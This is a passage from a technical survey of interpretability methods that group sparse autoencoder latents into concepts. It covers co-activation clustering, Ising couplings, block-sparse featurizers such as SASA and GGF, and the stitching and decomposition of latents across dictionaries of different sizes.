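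At a threshold of 0.20, almost all the latents merge into one cluster. Connected components are prone to this because if $a$ correlates with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, all three join, even if $a$ and $c$ are unrelated. The four clusters do not depend entirely on the chosen threshold, since they keep most of their members at 0.40. Greedy modularity maximisation, which has no threshold, also puts 94.3% of the latents in the same clusters. But Gagvani and colleagues could reject 0.20 because they saw that the merged cluster mixed different kinds of driving. A bad threshold is harder to recognise for a concept whose latents nobody has identified.

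In *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025) criticise this two-step procedure in general, arguing that a cutoff chosen without regard to the clustering discards information and can impose clusters where none exist. They instead use one criterion, how briefly a model can describe the data, to choose both the cutoff and the clusters. Their method worked better than standard ones on synthetic data and on gene activity data from the human brain, but they did not test it on SAE latents.

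### Exclusive members and shared topics

Grouping latents by co-activation can fail even with an ideal threshold, because members of a group need not be active together. When latents tile a concept, each day of the week may have its own latent, and because a token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", those latents won't be active together. Latents for "judge" and "defendant" may often be active together because both words appear in writing about trials. A co-activation measure would then group "judge" with "defendant" because they share a topic, but separate the days of the week, which belong to one concept.

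Which latents co-occur also depends on the unit of counting. Over whole documents, the latents for Monday and Tuesday do co-occur, since many texts mention several days, but so do many more latents that share only a topic.

Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, whether two latents attract or exclude each other. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used it to cluster an SAE of about 65,000 latents trained on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and single latents were often too narrow to describe a behaviour. For latents $g$ and $h$, they computed

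$$\frac{H_g + H_h - H_{gh}}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}.$$

The entropies $H_g$ and $H_h$ measure how hard it is to predict whether each latent is active on a given sample, and $H_{gh}$ does the same for the pair. The numerator is the mutual information. Dividing it by the denominator puts rare and common latents on the same scale, from 0 for independent latents to 1 for latents that are active on exactly the same samples.

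The researchers kept the top 1% of latent pairs, about 21 million of 2.1 billion, as links in a network. The Leiden algorithm then divided the network into communities, which are sets of latents more strongly linked to each other than chance would predict. After they dropped communities of fewer than four latents, 814 remained.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues used the preference data alone to predict which clusters would become more or less active in the model's responses after training on that data. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variance in the actual changes. This is good evidence that the clusters summarise a dataset well, but weaker evidence that each represents a single concept. For example, one cluster covers scripture, doctrine and worship in both Judaism and Christianity, which is closer to a topic than a single concept.

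Keeping the top 1% of pairs fixes the number of links regardless of how closely the latents are related, so even a dictionary of unrelated latents would produce a network. The Leiden algorithm also puts each latent in only one community, so the latent for "short" can't belong to both a "starts with S" group and an adjective group.

### Ising couplings

Mutual information has a further weakness when latents are rare, because it hardly registers exclusion. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, whose work on manifolds introduced the distinction between capture, shattering and dilution, use a measure that does. They borrow the Ising model from physics, which assigns a probability to every combination of on and off states:

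$$\ln p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

Here $s_i$ is $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the states of all the other latents are known. With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form,

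$$J = \frac14 \ln \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both are active, $p_{10}$ that only the first is, and so on. The table compares the measures for two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens.

| Relation between the latents | Tokens with both active | Correlation | Normalised mutual information | Coupling $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
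| Together half the time | 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| Almost never together | 0.0001% | −0.01 | 0.002 | −1.16 |

The exclusive pair looks almost independent by correlation and mutual information, but its coupling is nearly as strong as the overlapping pair's. A method that keeps only the pairs with the highest mutual information could therefore miss exclusive members, unless they co-occur elsewhere in the same sample.

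Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fit the couplings to predict each latent's state from the states of the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then apply the Louvain algorithm, another community-detection method, to the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so attraction and exclusion count equally. Finally, they check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation in each group's activations.

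Conditioning on the other latents also reduces the effect of topic. If latents for legal writing explain why the "judge" and "defendant" latents are active in the same texts, the direct coupling between those two can be close to zero. But a topic or other shared cause that no latent in the dictionary represents can still produce a coupling.

The researchers used labelled examples to pick three latents each for colours, days and temperature, then tested how well five measures recovered these known groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when another is) separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation of activation strengths did not show the groups. The fifth measure was pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of $p_{ab}/(p_a p_b)$.

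This is direct evidence against relying on decoder directions, but the test involved only nine latents. The success of conditional co-activation also suggests that members of the same group were often active together, since the measure can't join latents that never are. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about members that are never active together, where couplings should have the greatest advantage.

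In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the method found communities for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found one that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

The signs of the couplings indicate how a group divides its concept. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues place current SAEs in the dilution regime and note that it does not produce clearly defined communities, which makes grouping after training unreliable.

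Mutual exclusion is also hard to test for rare latents. If two latents are each active on one token in 10,000, chance predicts a single joint activation in 100 million tokens, so finding none in a smaller sample doesn't show that they exclude each other. Even when exclusion is easy to detect, it may not indicate a shared concept, because latents for any two different words never activate on the same token. Exclusion suggests a shared concept only where both latents would otherwise be likely to activate, as with latents for Monday and Tuesday in a phrase that needs a day of the week.

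### Similar effects on the output

Latents might also belong together because they affect the model's output in the same way. To measure latent $j$'s effect on a prompt $c$, one removes the latent from the SAE's reconstruction and records the change in the model's logits:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \mathrm{logits}\big(\hat h^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} d_j\big) - \mathrm{logits}\big(\hat h^{(c)}\big).$$

If each latent had a characteristic effect, researchers could average $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ over prompts and group latents whose averages point in similar directions.

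In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, using three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction across prompts. Others had effects that varied within a small subspace, so comparing subspaces might group some of them, but the researchers found no such structure for most latents.

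Effects vary even more for latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing such a latent affects the logit of "apple" on one prompt and that of "car" on another. Of 239 latents the researchers selected from such tasks, three had a consistent direction.

Such latents can still matter as a group. In one task, each prompt linked trigger words to labels, and the model had to output the right label. Hoang and colleagues selected nine latents from a top-k dictionary because they were active on nearly all the prompts, whatever the words and labels. Removing the nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. None of the nine had a consistent effect direction, so grouping by effect would probably have missed them.

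### Labels, example texts and circuit diagrams

If latents already have text labels, the labels can guide the search. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that converts the labels and a key phrase into vectors, then selects the latents whose labels are closest to the phrase, for example the top 100. For a broad concept, a language model can propose several phrases, and the group is the union of the results. This assumes that a latent's label reflects the concept. A search for weekdays should find a latent labeled "Monday", but a search for "starts with S" is unlikely to return one labeled "short". A fixed cutoff also causes errors, because if a concept has seven latents, a list of 100 includes at least 93 others.

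People often group latents by hand in circuit diagrams, which show how latents in different layers influence one another as a model answers a prompt. A diagram can contain hundreds of latents, so researchers merge those with similar roles into "supernodes". For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode might contain the latents related to Texas. A person can consider the whole context when forming groups, but the work is slow. The diagram also includes only latents that are active on that prompt, so a "starts with S" supernode made from a prompt about snakes would lack the latent for "short".

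Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compared ways to automate this step. Their own method represents each latent by the model's activation vectors on the tokens where the latent is most active, weighted by how active the latent is on each token. It measures the distance between two latents by optimal transport, which finds the smallest total movement that turns one set of weighted vectors into the other.

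In the test used to score the supernodes, a language model described what half of a supernode's latents had in common. It then had to pick out the remaining members from a mixture that included latents from other supernodes. The table gives the accuracy on Gemma 2 2B.

| Grouping method | Circuits of 50 latents | Circuits of 200 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Language model | 0.58 | Not possible |
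| Distance between decoder directions | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Estimated effect of one latent on another | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A language model that reads the latents' texts groups them fairly well in small circuits. With 200 latents, the texts no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Decoder cosine and optimal transport both scored 0.69 on GPT-2's smaller circuits, so the ranking of methods depends on the model. The scoring also favours groups with a theme that a language model can describe from example texts. It could penalise a correct "starts with S" group for including a latent that seems to be about the word "short".

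### Selection with a labelled probe

Labelled examples offer a more direct way to find members. A linear probe has a weight vector $w$, and its output on an activation vector is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. Since the SAE approximates $h$ as a sum of decoder directions,

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks latents by $|w \cdot d_i|$, their alignment with the probe, and one could take the top of this list as the group. (Latents with a negative value count against the concept.)

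This ranking ignores how strongly each latent activates, so it places the weakly aligned but very active latent for "short" among many unrelated latents. Multiplying alignment by activation fixes this for the word "short", but averaging over all words that start with S would again give the latent little weight, because it is active on few of them. K-sparse probing has the same problem.

A probe also learns whatever separates its training examples. If all the Welsh examples are legal notices, a probe for Welsh may rely partly on latents for legal writing. A latent can contribute to the probe's output without affecting the model's behaviour, so *Decodability is Not Causality* follows its ranking with interventions on the latents.

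### Turning a group into a score

Let $G$ be the set of members. The simplest readout reports the concept whenever any member is active. The maximum, $\max_{i \in G} z_i$, and the sum, $\sum_{i \in G} z_i$, also take account of how strongly they are active. A projection weights each member by how far its direction points along the concept direction $p$, a vector of length 1:

$$r(z) = \sum_{i \in G} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p).$$

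If $G$ contained every latent, this would be a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, up to a constant. A smaller group keeps only some of the terms.

The absorption example shows how the readouts differ. The concept is the parent feature $f_1$, the group contains the parent and child latents, and each decoder direction has length 1.

| Input | Maximum | Sum | Projection onto $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
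| Parent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Parent and child, no absorption | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Parent and child, full absorption | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Child without parent, after full absorption | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

The parent has the same strength in the first three rows, but only the projection gives all three the same score. The sum rises to 1.41 with an absorbing child because the child latent's activation also includes the child's own direction. The effect is larger for "short", whose latent is so active that a sum would score the word about five times as high as an ordinary word that starts with S, while a projection would score the two about equally.

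In the last row, the parent is absent, so the correct score is 0. The projection still gives 1.0, because the absorbing latent adds the parent's direction whenever it is active. The two activations are the same as in the row above, so no readout that uses only them can correct this. A probe on the original activation vector could correct it, because $h \cdot f_1$ is 0 here.

A projection onto one direction also can't distinguish all the values on a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared several ways to recover such values from a group of latents, using days and colours. The most accurate was to project the model's activation vector onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions, rather than use the latents' activations as coordinates or reconstruct the vector from those latents alone. The projection uses the latents only to define the subspace, so it doesn't depend on whether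 each latent is active at the right time.

Group size affects the simpler readouts. Suppose each of 20 members is falsely active on 0.1% of tokens, independently of the others. The "any member" rule then gives a false detection on about 2% of tokens. If the concept is present on 1% of tokens, precision is at most about a third, even with perfect recall. A higher activation threshold would remove some of these errors, but it would also miss some true cases where a member is only weakly active.

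Sums have a similar problem when a user compares groups, because large groups tend to have higher totals. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues avoided this by averaging over the cluster's members, counting each latent as present in a response if it was active on more than 1% of the tokens. An average suits latents that are active together, but gives low scores to groups whose members exclude one another. With 24 latents around a circle and one active at a time, the average is 1/24 of the active latent's value.

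Trained weights are the most flexible option. Logistic regression on labelled examples can fit a score $\sum_{i \in G} w_i z_i + b$, giving negative weights to latents that indicate a false detection. It needs enough examples of every part of the concept, because a latent that is never active in the training data gets no useful weight. Like the probe, it can learn accidental associations.

### What a definition must specify

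A complete definition of a group must include its members, their weights, the readout, the threshold above which the concept counts as present, and the data used to choose them. For "starts with S", the members could be latents 6510 and 1085 of the layer 3 Gemma Scope dictionary, weighted by their cosines with the probe, about 0.6 and 0.12. The readout could be the weighted sum of their activations, and the threshold could be half the typical score of a word that starts with S, measured on the first-letter prompts.

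With equal weights, the same two latents would give "short" a much higher score than other words. If the sample of prompts had not included "short", there would have been no reason to add latent 1085. For a detector for whole texts, the readout must also include a rule for combining token scores. The maximum suits a concept that may appear in a single word, while the share of tokens above the threshold suits one that runs through a text, such as a formal tone.

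## Dictionaries trained to contain groups

Researchers who group latents after training try to reassemble concepts that training has divided. They can instead fix the groups, called blocks, before training, so that each block switches on or off as a whole during training.

### Penalising blocks instead of latents

The idea comes from regression. A predictor such as a person's home region enters a regression as several on-off variables, which make sense only together. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied how to select such variables as groups. Their group lasso penalises

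$$\sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2,$$

where $z_g$ lists the values in block $g$. Jenatton and colleagues' tree penalty has the same form, but its groups are nested, whereas these don't overlap.

A circle of radius 1 shows how penalizing a block's norm differs from penalizing each latent. Suppose two latents at right angles reconstruct the circle, and their activations can be negative. At a point on one of the axes, the sum of the activations' sizes and the block's norm are both 1. At a point halfway between the axes, each activation is 0.71, so the sum is 1.41, but the norm is still 1. A third latent pointing at the halfway point would lower the sum there to 1, so a penalty on each latent favors splitting the circle among more latents. The block penalty is already 1 at every point, so using the third latent instead would not lower it.

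*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version of this result. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation shrinks both activations by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of $(\lambda, \lambda)$ when both are positive. Adding a latent lowers the loss whenever the error's component in its direction exceeds $\lambda$. Along the diagonal that component is $1.41\lambda$, so a new latent there lowers the loss even though the original two could already reconstruct every point. The proof doesn't cover top-k SAEs, which have no such penalty, but these can split features for another reason. If at most $k$ latents can be active for a feature with $m > k$ dimensions, the total number of latents needed to reconstruct it to within a distance $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$. For a three-dimensional feature with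 one active latent, halving the allowed error quadruples this bound.

Blocks can also make it easier to identify which parts of a dictionary produced a vector. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, define a code as block-sparse if few of its blocks are nonzero, however many values each block contains. If the directions within each block are at right angles and have length 1, a step-by-step search finds the correct $s$ blocks whenever

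$$s < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between a vector in one block's span and a vector in another's. For five active blocks of three latents, $\mu$ must be below 0.11. With 15 separate latents, the same formula requires every pair to have a cosine below 0.034. The block condition is never the stricter of the two, because $\mu$ is at most three times the largest cosine between individual latents. But the guarantee assumes a known dictionary and no noise, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary and usually selects latents in a single step.

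### The block-sparse featurizer

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built an SAE of this kind, which they call a block-sparse featurizer (BSF). They assume that an activation vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each lying in a subspace of $b$ dimensions:

$$h = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ is the set of concepts present, the $b$ columns of $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ gives the position within the block, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Suppose each concept is present with probability $\pi$ and, when present, is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume $V$. The most probable code then minimises

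$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert h - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The cost depends on how many blocks are active but not on where the point lies within each one.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues tested three approximations. The one they used most, the Grassmannian BSF, works as follows:

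1. It computes $z_g = \gamma D_g^\top h$ for every block, where $\gamma$ is a single learned scale.
2. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$ and sets the others to zero.
3. It adds up the contributions $D_g z_g$ of the remaining blocks.

Training minimises only the squared reconstruction error and keeps the directions in each block at right angles and of length 1. This constraint makes the norm of $z_g$ equal the length of the block's contribution, so step 2 keeps the blocks that contribute most. The second version learns a separate encoder, and the third replaces the top-k rule with the group lasso penalty. None of the versions uses ReLU, so the coordinates can be negative. Two coordinates can therefore represent a whole circle, while ordinary latents need three.

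In the earlier three-latent example, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a top-k SAE with $k=1$ kept only the third latent for $h = (3.1, 3.9)$. If the first two latents form a block, the block's norm is 4.982, just above the third latent's 4.980, so the selection rule keeps the block, which reconstructs $h$ exactly.

### Results on synthetic shapes and images

Fel and colleagues first tested whether BSFs recover known concepts. They placed 128 shapes, half straight lines and half curved, in 128 dimensions and summed four at a time. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three BSFs averaged 0.93 to 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. A top-k SAE reached about 0.53, even when it could use as many latents as the shape had dimensions. The data follow the BSF's assumptions,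 so the test favours BSFs.

Fel and colleagues also compared dictionaries on DINOv3, an image model whose true features are unknown, by the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because a description only has to specify which blocks are active. Choosing 4 of 1,000 blocks takes about 35 bits, while choosing 12 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 110. The total also includes bits for the values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. The total was lowest with two to four directions per block for the Grassmannian BSF, and with one to three for the version with a separate encoder. The minima were shallow, and they trust the general trend more than any exact width.

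They also conclude that DINOv3's concepts have about three dimensions on average, but this figure depends on the measure. It comes from stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction. Blocks of 16 directions appear to use about ten of them when measured by effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions.

A clearer success involves InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents fill the gaps between these neurons, but each still covers only a narrow range. One block of 16 directions was active at every orientation. As the researchers rotated a curve through a full turn, 59% of the variance in the block's contribution came from a pattern that completed one cycle, 18% from one that completed two and 12% from one that completed three. The two-cycle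 pattern explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180°. When they passed a signal containing only the one-cycle pattern and matching noise through the same block, the output contained almost none of the other two patterns.

All of these networks process or generate images. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, would be a poor match for language.

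### Concepts that still split

Even when a block is wide enough for a concept, training may not put the whole concept there. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained Grassmannian BSFs on similar synthetic data, with 256 blocks of three directions for 128 shapes. They compared the BSFs with an SAE of the same size, with and without grouping the SAE's latents after training. One dataset combined shapes independently, and in the other some shapes tended to occur together. The table gives the average share of a shape's variance that each method recovered.

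| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by principal components of activations | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping latents after training closes much of the gap when shapes are independent. It does worse when they are correlated, because it relies on which latents are active together and can merge shapes that only co-occur. The BSF doesn't have this weakness, but it still split some shapes between two blocks, even though any of the shapes could fit in one. The shapes that split varied with the training seed. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every shape split.

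Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to learn the same shape at about the same time, but their directions then diverged until they were nearly at right angles. Each block ended up with a different part of the shape's subspace, so removing either would have increased the reconstruction error. This differs from tiling, in which each latent covers a different range of values.

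To prevent such splits, they made similar blocks compete. Their selection rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. The winner must then reconstruct more of the shape by itself. If two blocks' overlap later passes a higher threshold, the one with more wins excludes the other whenever they compete from then on. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data. In image models trained on real data, however, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to ablate quite a few at once to see an effect.

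### Subspace-aware SAEs in language models

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tests blocks on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Its method, SASA, also keeps the groups with the largest norms, but has a separate encoder $E_g$ for each group and adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*.$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ turns an activation vector into the group's contribution. Its nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each independent direction. The penalty on this norm shrinks directions that contribute little, so a group can use fewer dimensions than its width allows.

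The main GPT-2 dictionary had 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. The researchers compared it with SAEs with the same total number of latents and the same average number active. One test used ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. For each family, the researchers chose the units that best detected any member, then trained a linear classifier on those units' activations to predict which member was present.

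| Budget | SASA | Best SAE baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One group, or up to six latents | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Up to four groups, or 24 latents | 94.8% | 86.7% |

The larger budget cuts the gap from 17 percentage points to 8, so much of the information missing from the six SAE latents was available elsewhere in the dictionary. The selection rule also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. A unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples, which would normally exclude a latent that responds only to "Monday". Seven such latents, one per day, could identify the weekday almost perfectly. The test therefore shows that a SASA group can both detect a family and identify its members, but not that it beats a well-chosen group of ordinary latents.

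SASA also reduced absorption. On the first-letter task, its full absorption rate was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best baseline. This test scored SASA's latents individually, so the improvement didn't come from counting a group as one unit. The advantage was less consistent at other settings. With half as many active latents, the rate was 16.3% for SASA and 14.8% for a BatchTopK SAE.

In Mistral 7B, the researchers used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and removed the part of the activation at "Monday" in the subspace of the best weekday group. This lowered the total probability of a weekday name coming next from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing the second-best group's subspace lowered it only to 88.1%. The best group mattered, but the model could still recover much of the answer from elsewhere. Month names also activated more than one group. Among eight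 SASA groups selected for their response to month names, two accounted for 67% of the activity, while in an ordinary SAE, 12 of 77 selected latents accounted for 28%.

### Using object labels to guide groups

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) argue that a block has room for a whole concept, but that training does too little to keep the concept there. They address this with labelled objects in images. GGF collects the patches of DINOv3's input covered by each kind of object and uses their strongest shared directions to initialise one group per category. After a period of ordinary reconstruction training, it adds two losses. One trains a selected group to reconstruct the difference between an object's activations and those of the surrounding image, and the other trains a selected group to respond on the object rather than the background.

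With 4,096 groups, guidance doubled the score for how much of this difference a single group reconstructed, from 21.4% to 42.8%. The losses produced most of the gain. Starting from object directions alone raised the score only to 23.6%, though it greatly improved how well groups located objects. Even with guidance, the selected groups missed much of the information about an object.

The groups also became easier to interpret. For dictionaries of 75 groups, AI reviewers compared pairs of images that strongly activated the same group, without knowing which method had produced the group. They found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for GGF and 59.9% for an unguided BSF. The figure was 67.9% for a BSF with the same object losses but without GGF's initialisation and adjustable loss weights.

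Chang and Krutsylo tested whether guidance helps with concepts it doesn't include by withholding some categories from it. They used labels to choose the best group for each withheld category and set its threshold. One GGF group detected 66.1% of the images containing the object, compared with 57.2% for an unguided BSF, with false-positive rates near 5% for both. GGF reached 90.6% when guidance included every category, so most of the benefit seems to require labels for the concept of interest. Someone with those labels could also train a linear probe. Guidance is more useful when the goal is a whole dictionary organised around known categories.

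### Choosing the width of a block

In all these methods, the researcher chooses a single width for all blocks before training. The table shows how this choice affected SASA on GPT-2, with 12,288 latents and 120 active per token. An output score of 100% means that using the reconstruction leaves the model's prediction loss unchanged. Absorption includes partial cases, and member prediction uses up to 24 latents.

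| Width | Output score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Wider groups greatly reduce absorption for families with many members but do little for first letters, where a top-k SAE of the same size scores 13.8%. This is expected if a property such as "starts with S" needs only one direction. No single width is best for both kinds of concept.

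If a concept has more dimensions than a block, it must span several blocks. Smaller concepts may share a block, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate linear features in a single one. One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its subspace. This group might be useful for representing time, but its norm alone doesn't distinguish a weekday from a year.

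Blocks of different widths might solve this problem, but Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get them to work. With an ordinary top-k rule, wide blocks are selected too often, because a vector's projection onto a plane is at least as long as its projection onto any line in that plane. The two-latent block beat the single latent in the example above for the same reason. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's width made training favour narrow blocks too much instead. SASA's nuclear norm penalty only partly adapts the width. In a synthetic test with groups of ten latents, it lowered the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above 1.

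### Reading and labelling a block

The individual latents in a BSF block have no fixed meaning. For any rotation $Q$,

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g),$$

so rotating the directions and the coordinates together leaves the block's contribution unchanged. The norm stays the same too, so the selection rule doesn't favour any set of axes. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to each block's contributions and use the resulting axes. This orders the axes by how much the contributions vary along them, which need not match any distinction a person would make. For points spread evenly around a circle, the variance is equal in every direction and even these axes are arbitrary.

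The norm is a natural way to detect whether a concept is present. It works for weekdays even if the days lie on a circle centred on zero, where no single direction would detect them all.

These advantages come with somewhat worse reconstruction. In the main GPT-2 comparison, SASA's output score was 98.7%, while the SAEs scored 99.6% to 99.7%, so SASA fell short of 100% by three to four times as much. Guidance also lowers the variance that a 4,096-group BSF explains, from 80.4% to 76.9%.

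Groups are also harder to label. Automatic labels predicted where a unit would be active with 83.2% accuracy for SASA groups and 86.3% to 88.4% for SAE latents. A group that covers many related values may be hard to describe in one phrase. The label describes only the group's norm, so distinguishing Monday from Tuesday within a group labelled "weekdays" still requires a classifier or a labelled map of the group's subspace.

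## Do features and groups persist in larger dictionaries?

A group of latents from one dictionary can't be used in a larger dictionary trained on the same model until someone finds the corresponding latents, some of which may not exist. Two studies seem to disagree about how many latents have counterparts. A 2025 study found that larger dictionaries add new latents and recombine old ones, and the set of latents showed no sign of stabilizing. An October 2026 study found that most latents in a medium-sized dictionary reappear in every larger one, and that general latents lost to splitting can return.

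### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and repeated part of the work on two Gemma Scope SAEs.

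Their test of completeness, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the combined SAE counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. Latents count as novel if this similarity is below 0.7 in GPT-2 or below 0.4 in Gemma 2 2B.

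For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest directions in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Adding these latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap in error between the two dictionaries. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete.

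A reconstruction latent from the larger dictionary has to replace latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents from the two dictionaries whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, and treat each connected set as a family. They then swap out the family's members in the smaller dictionary for those in the larger one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on reconstruction was less clear, because the error fell on average as the researchers moved from 768 latents to 12,288, but in an analysis of individual swaps, most raised it.

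Because of absorption, the swap has to involve a whole family. Suppose the smaller dictionary has only the parent latent from the earlier two-feature example, with direction $f_1$. A child latent with direction $f_2$ has a cosine of 0 with the parent and counts as novel. If the child has absorbed the parent, its direction is $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and the cosine is 0.71, so it counts as a reconstruction latent even though it adds the same new information. On an input of $f_1+f_2$, the smaller dictionary misses $f_2$ and has an error of 1. Adding the absorbing child gives $2f_1+f_2$, and the error is still 1. Replacing the smaller dictionary's parent with the larger dictionary's parent and child reduces the error to 0.

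Some families contained one small-dictionary latent and several large-dictionary ones, as in ordinary splitting. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary was close to several from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this second pattern as composition, as with the "red triangle" latent mentioned earlier. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per input but represents no additional colours or shapes.

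### Breaking a latent into parts

If large dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

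To check that the meta-latents were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse.

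However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. A model could also represent Einstein as a single feature whose direction happens to overlap with that of scientists. The experiment can't rule this out because it used only decoder directions.

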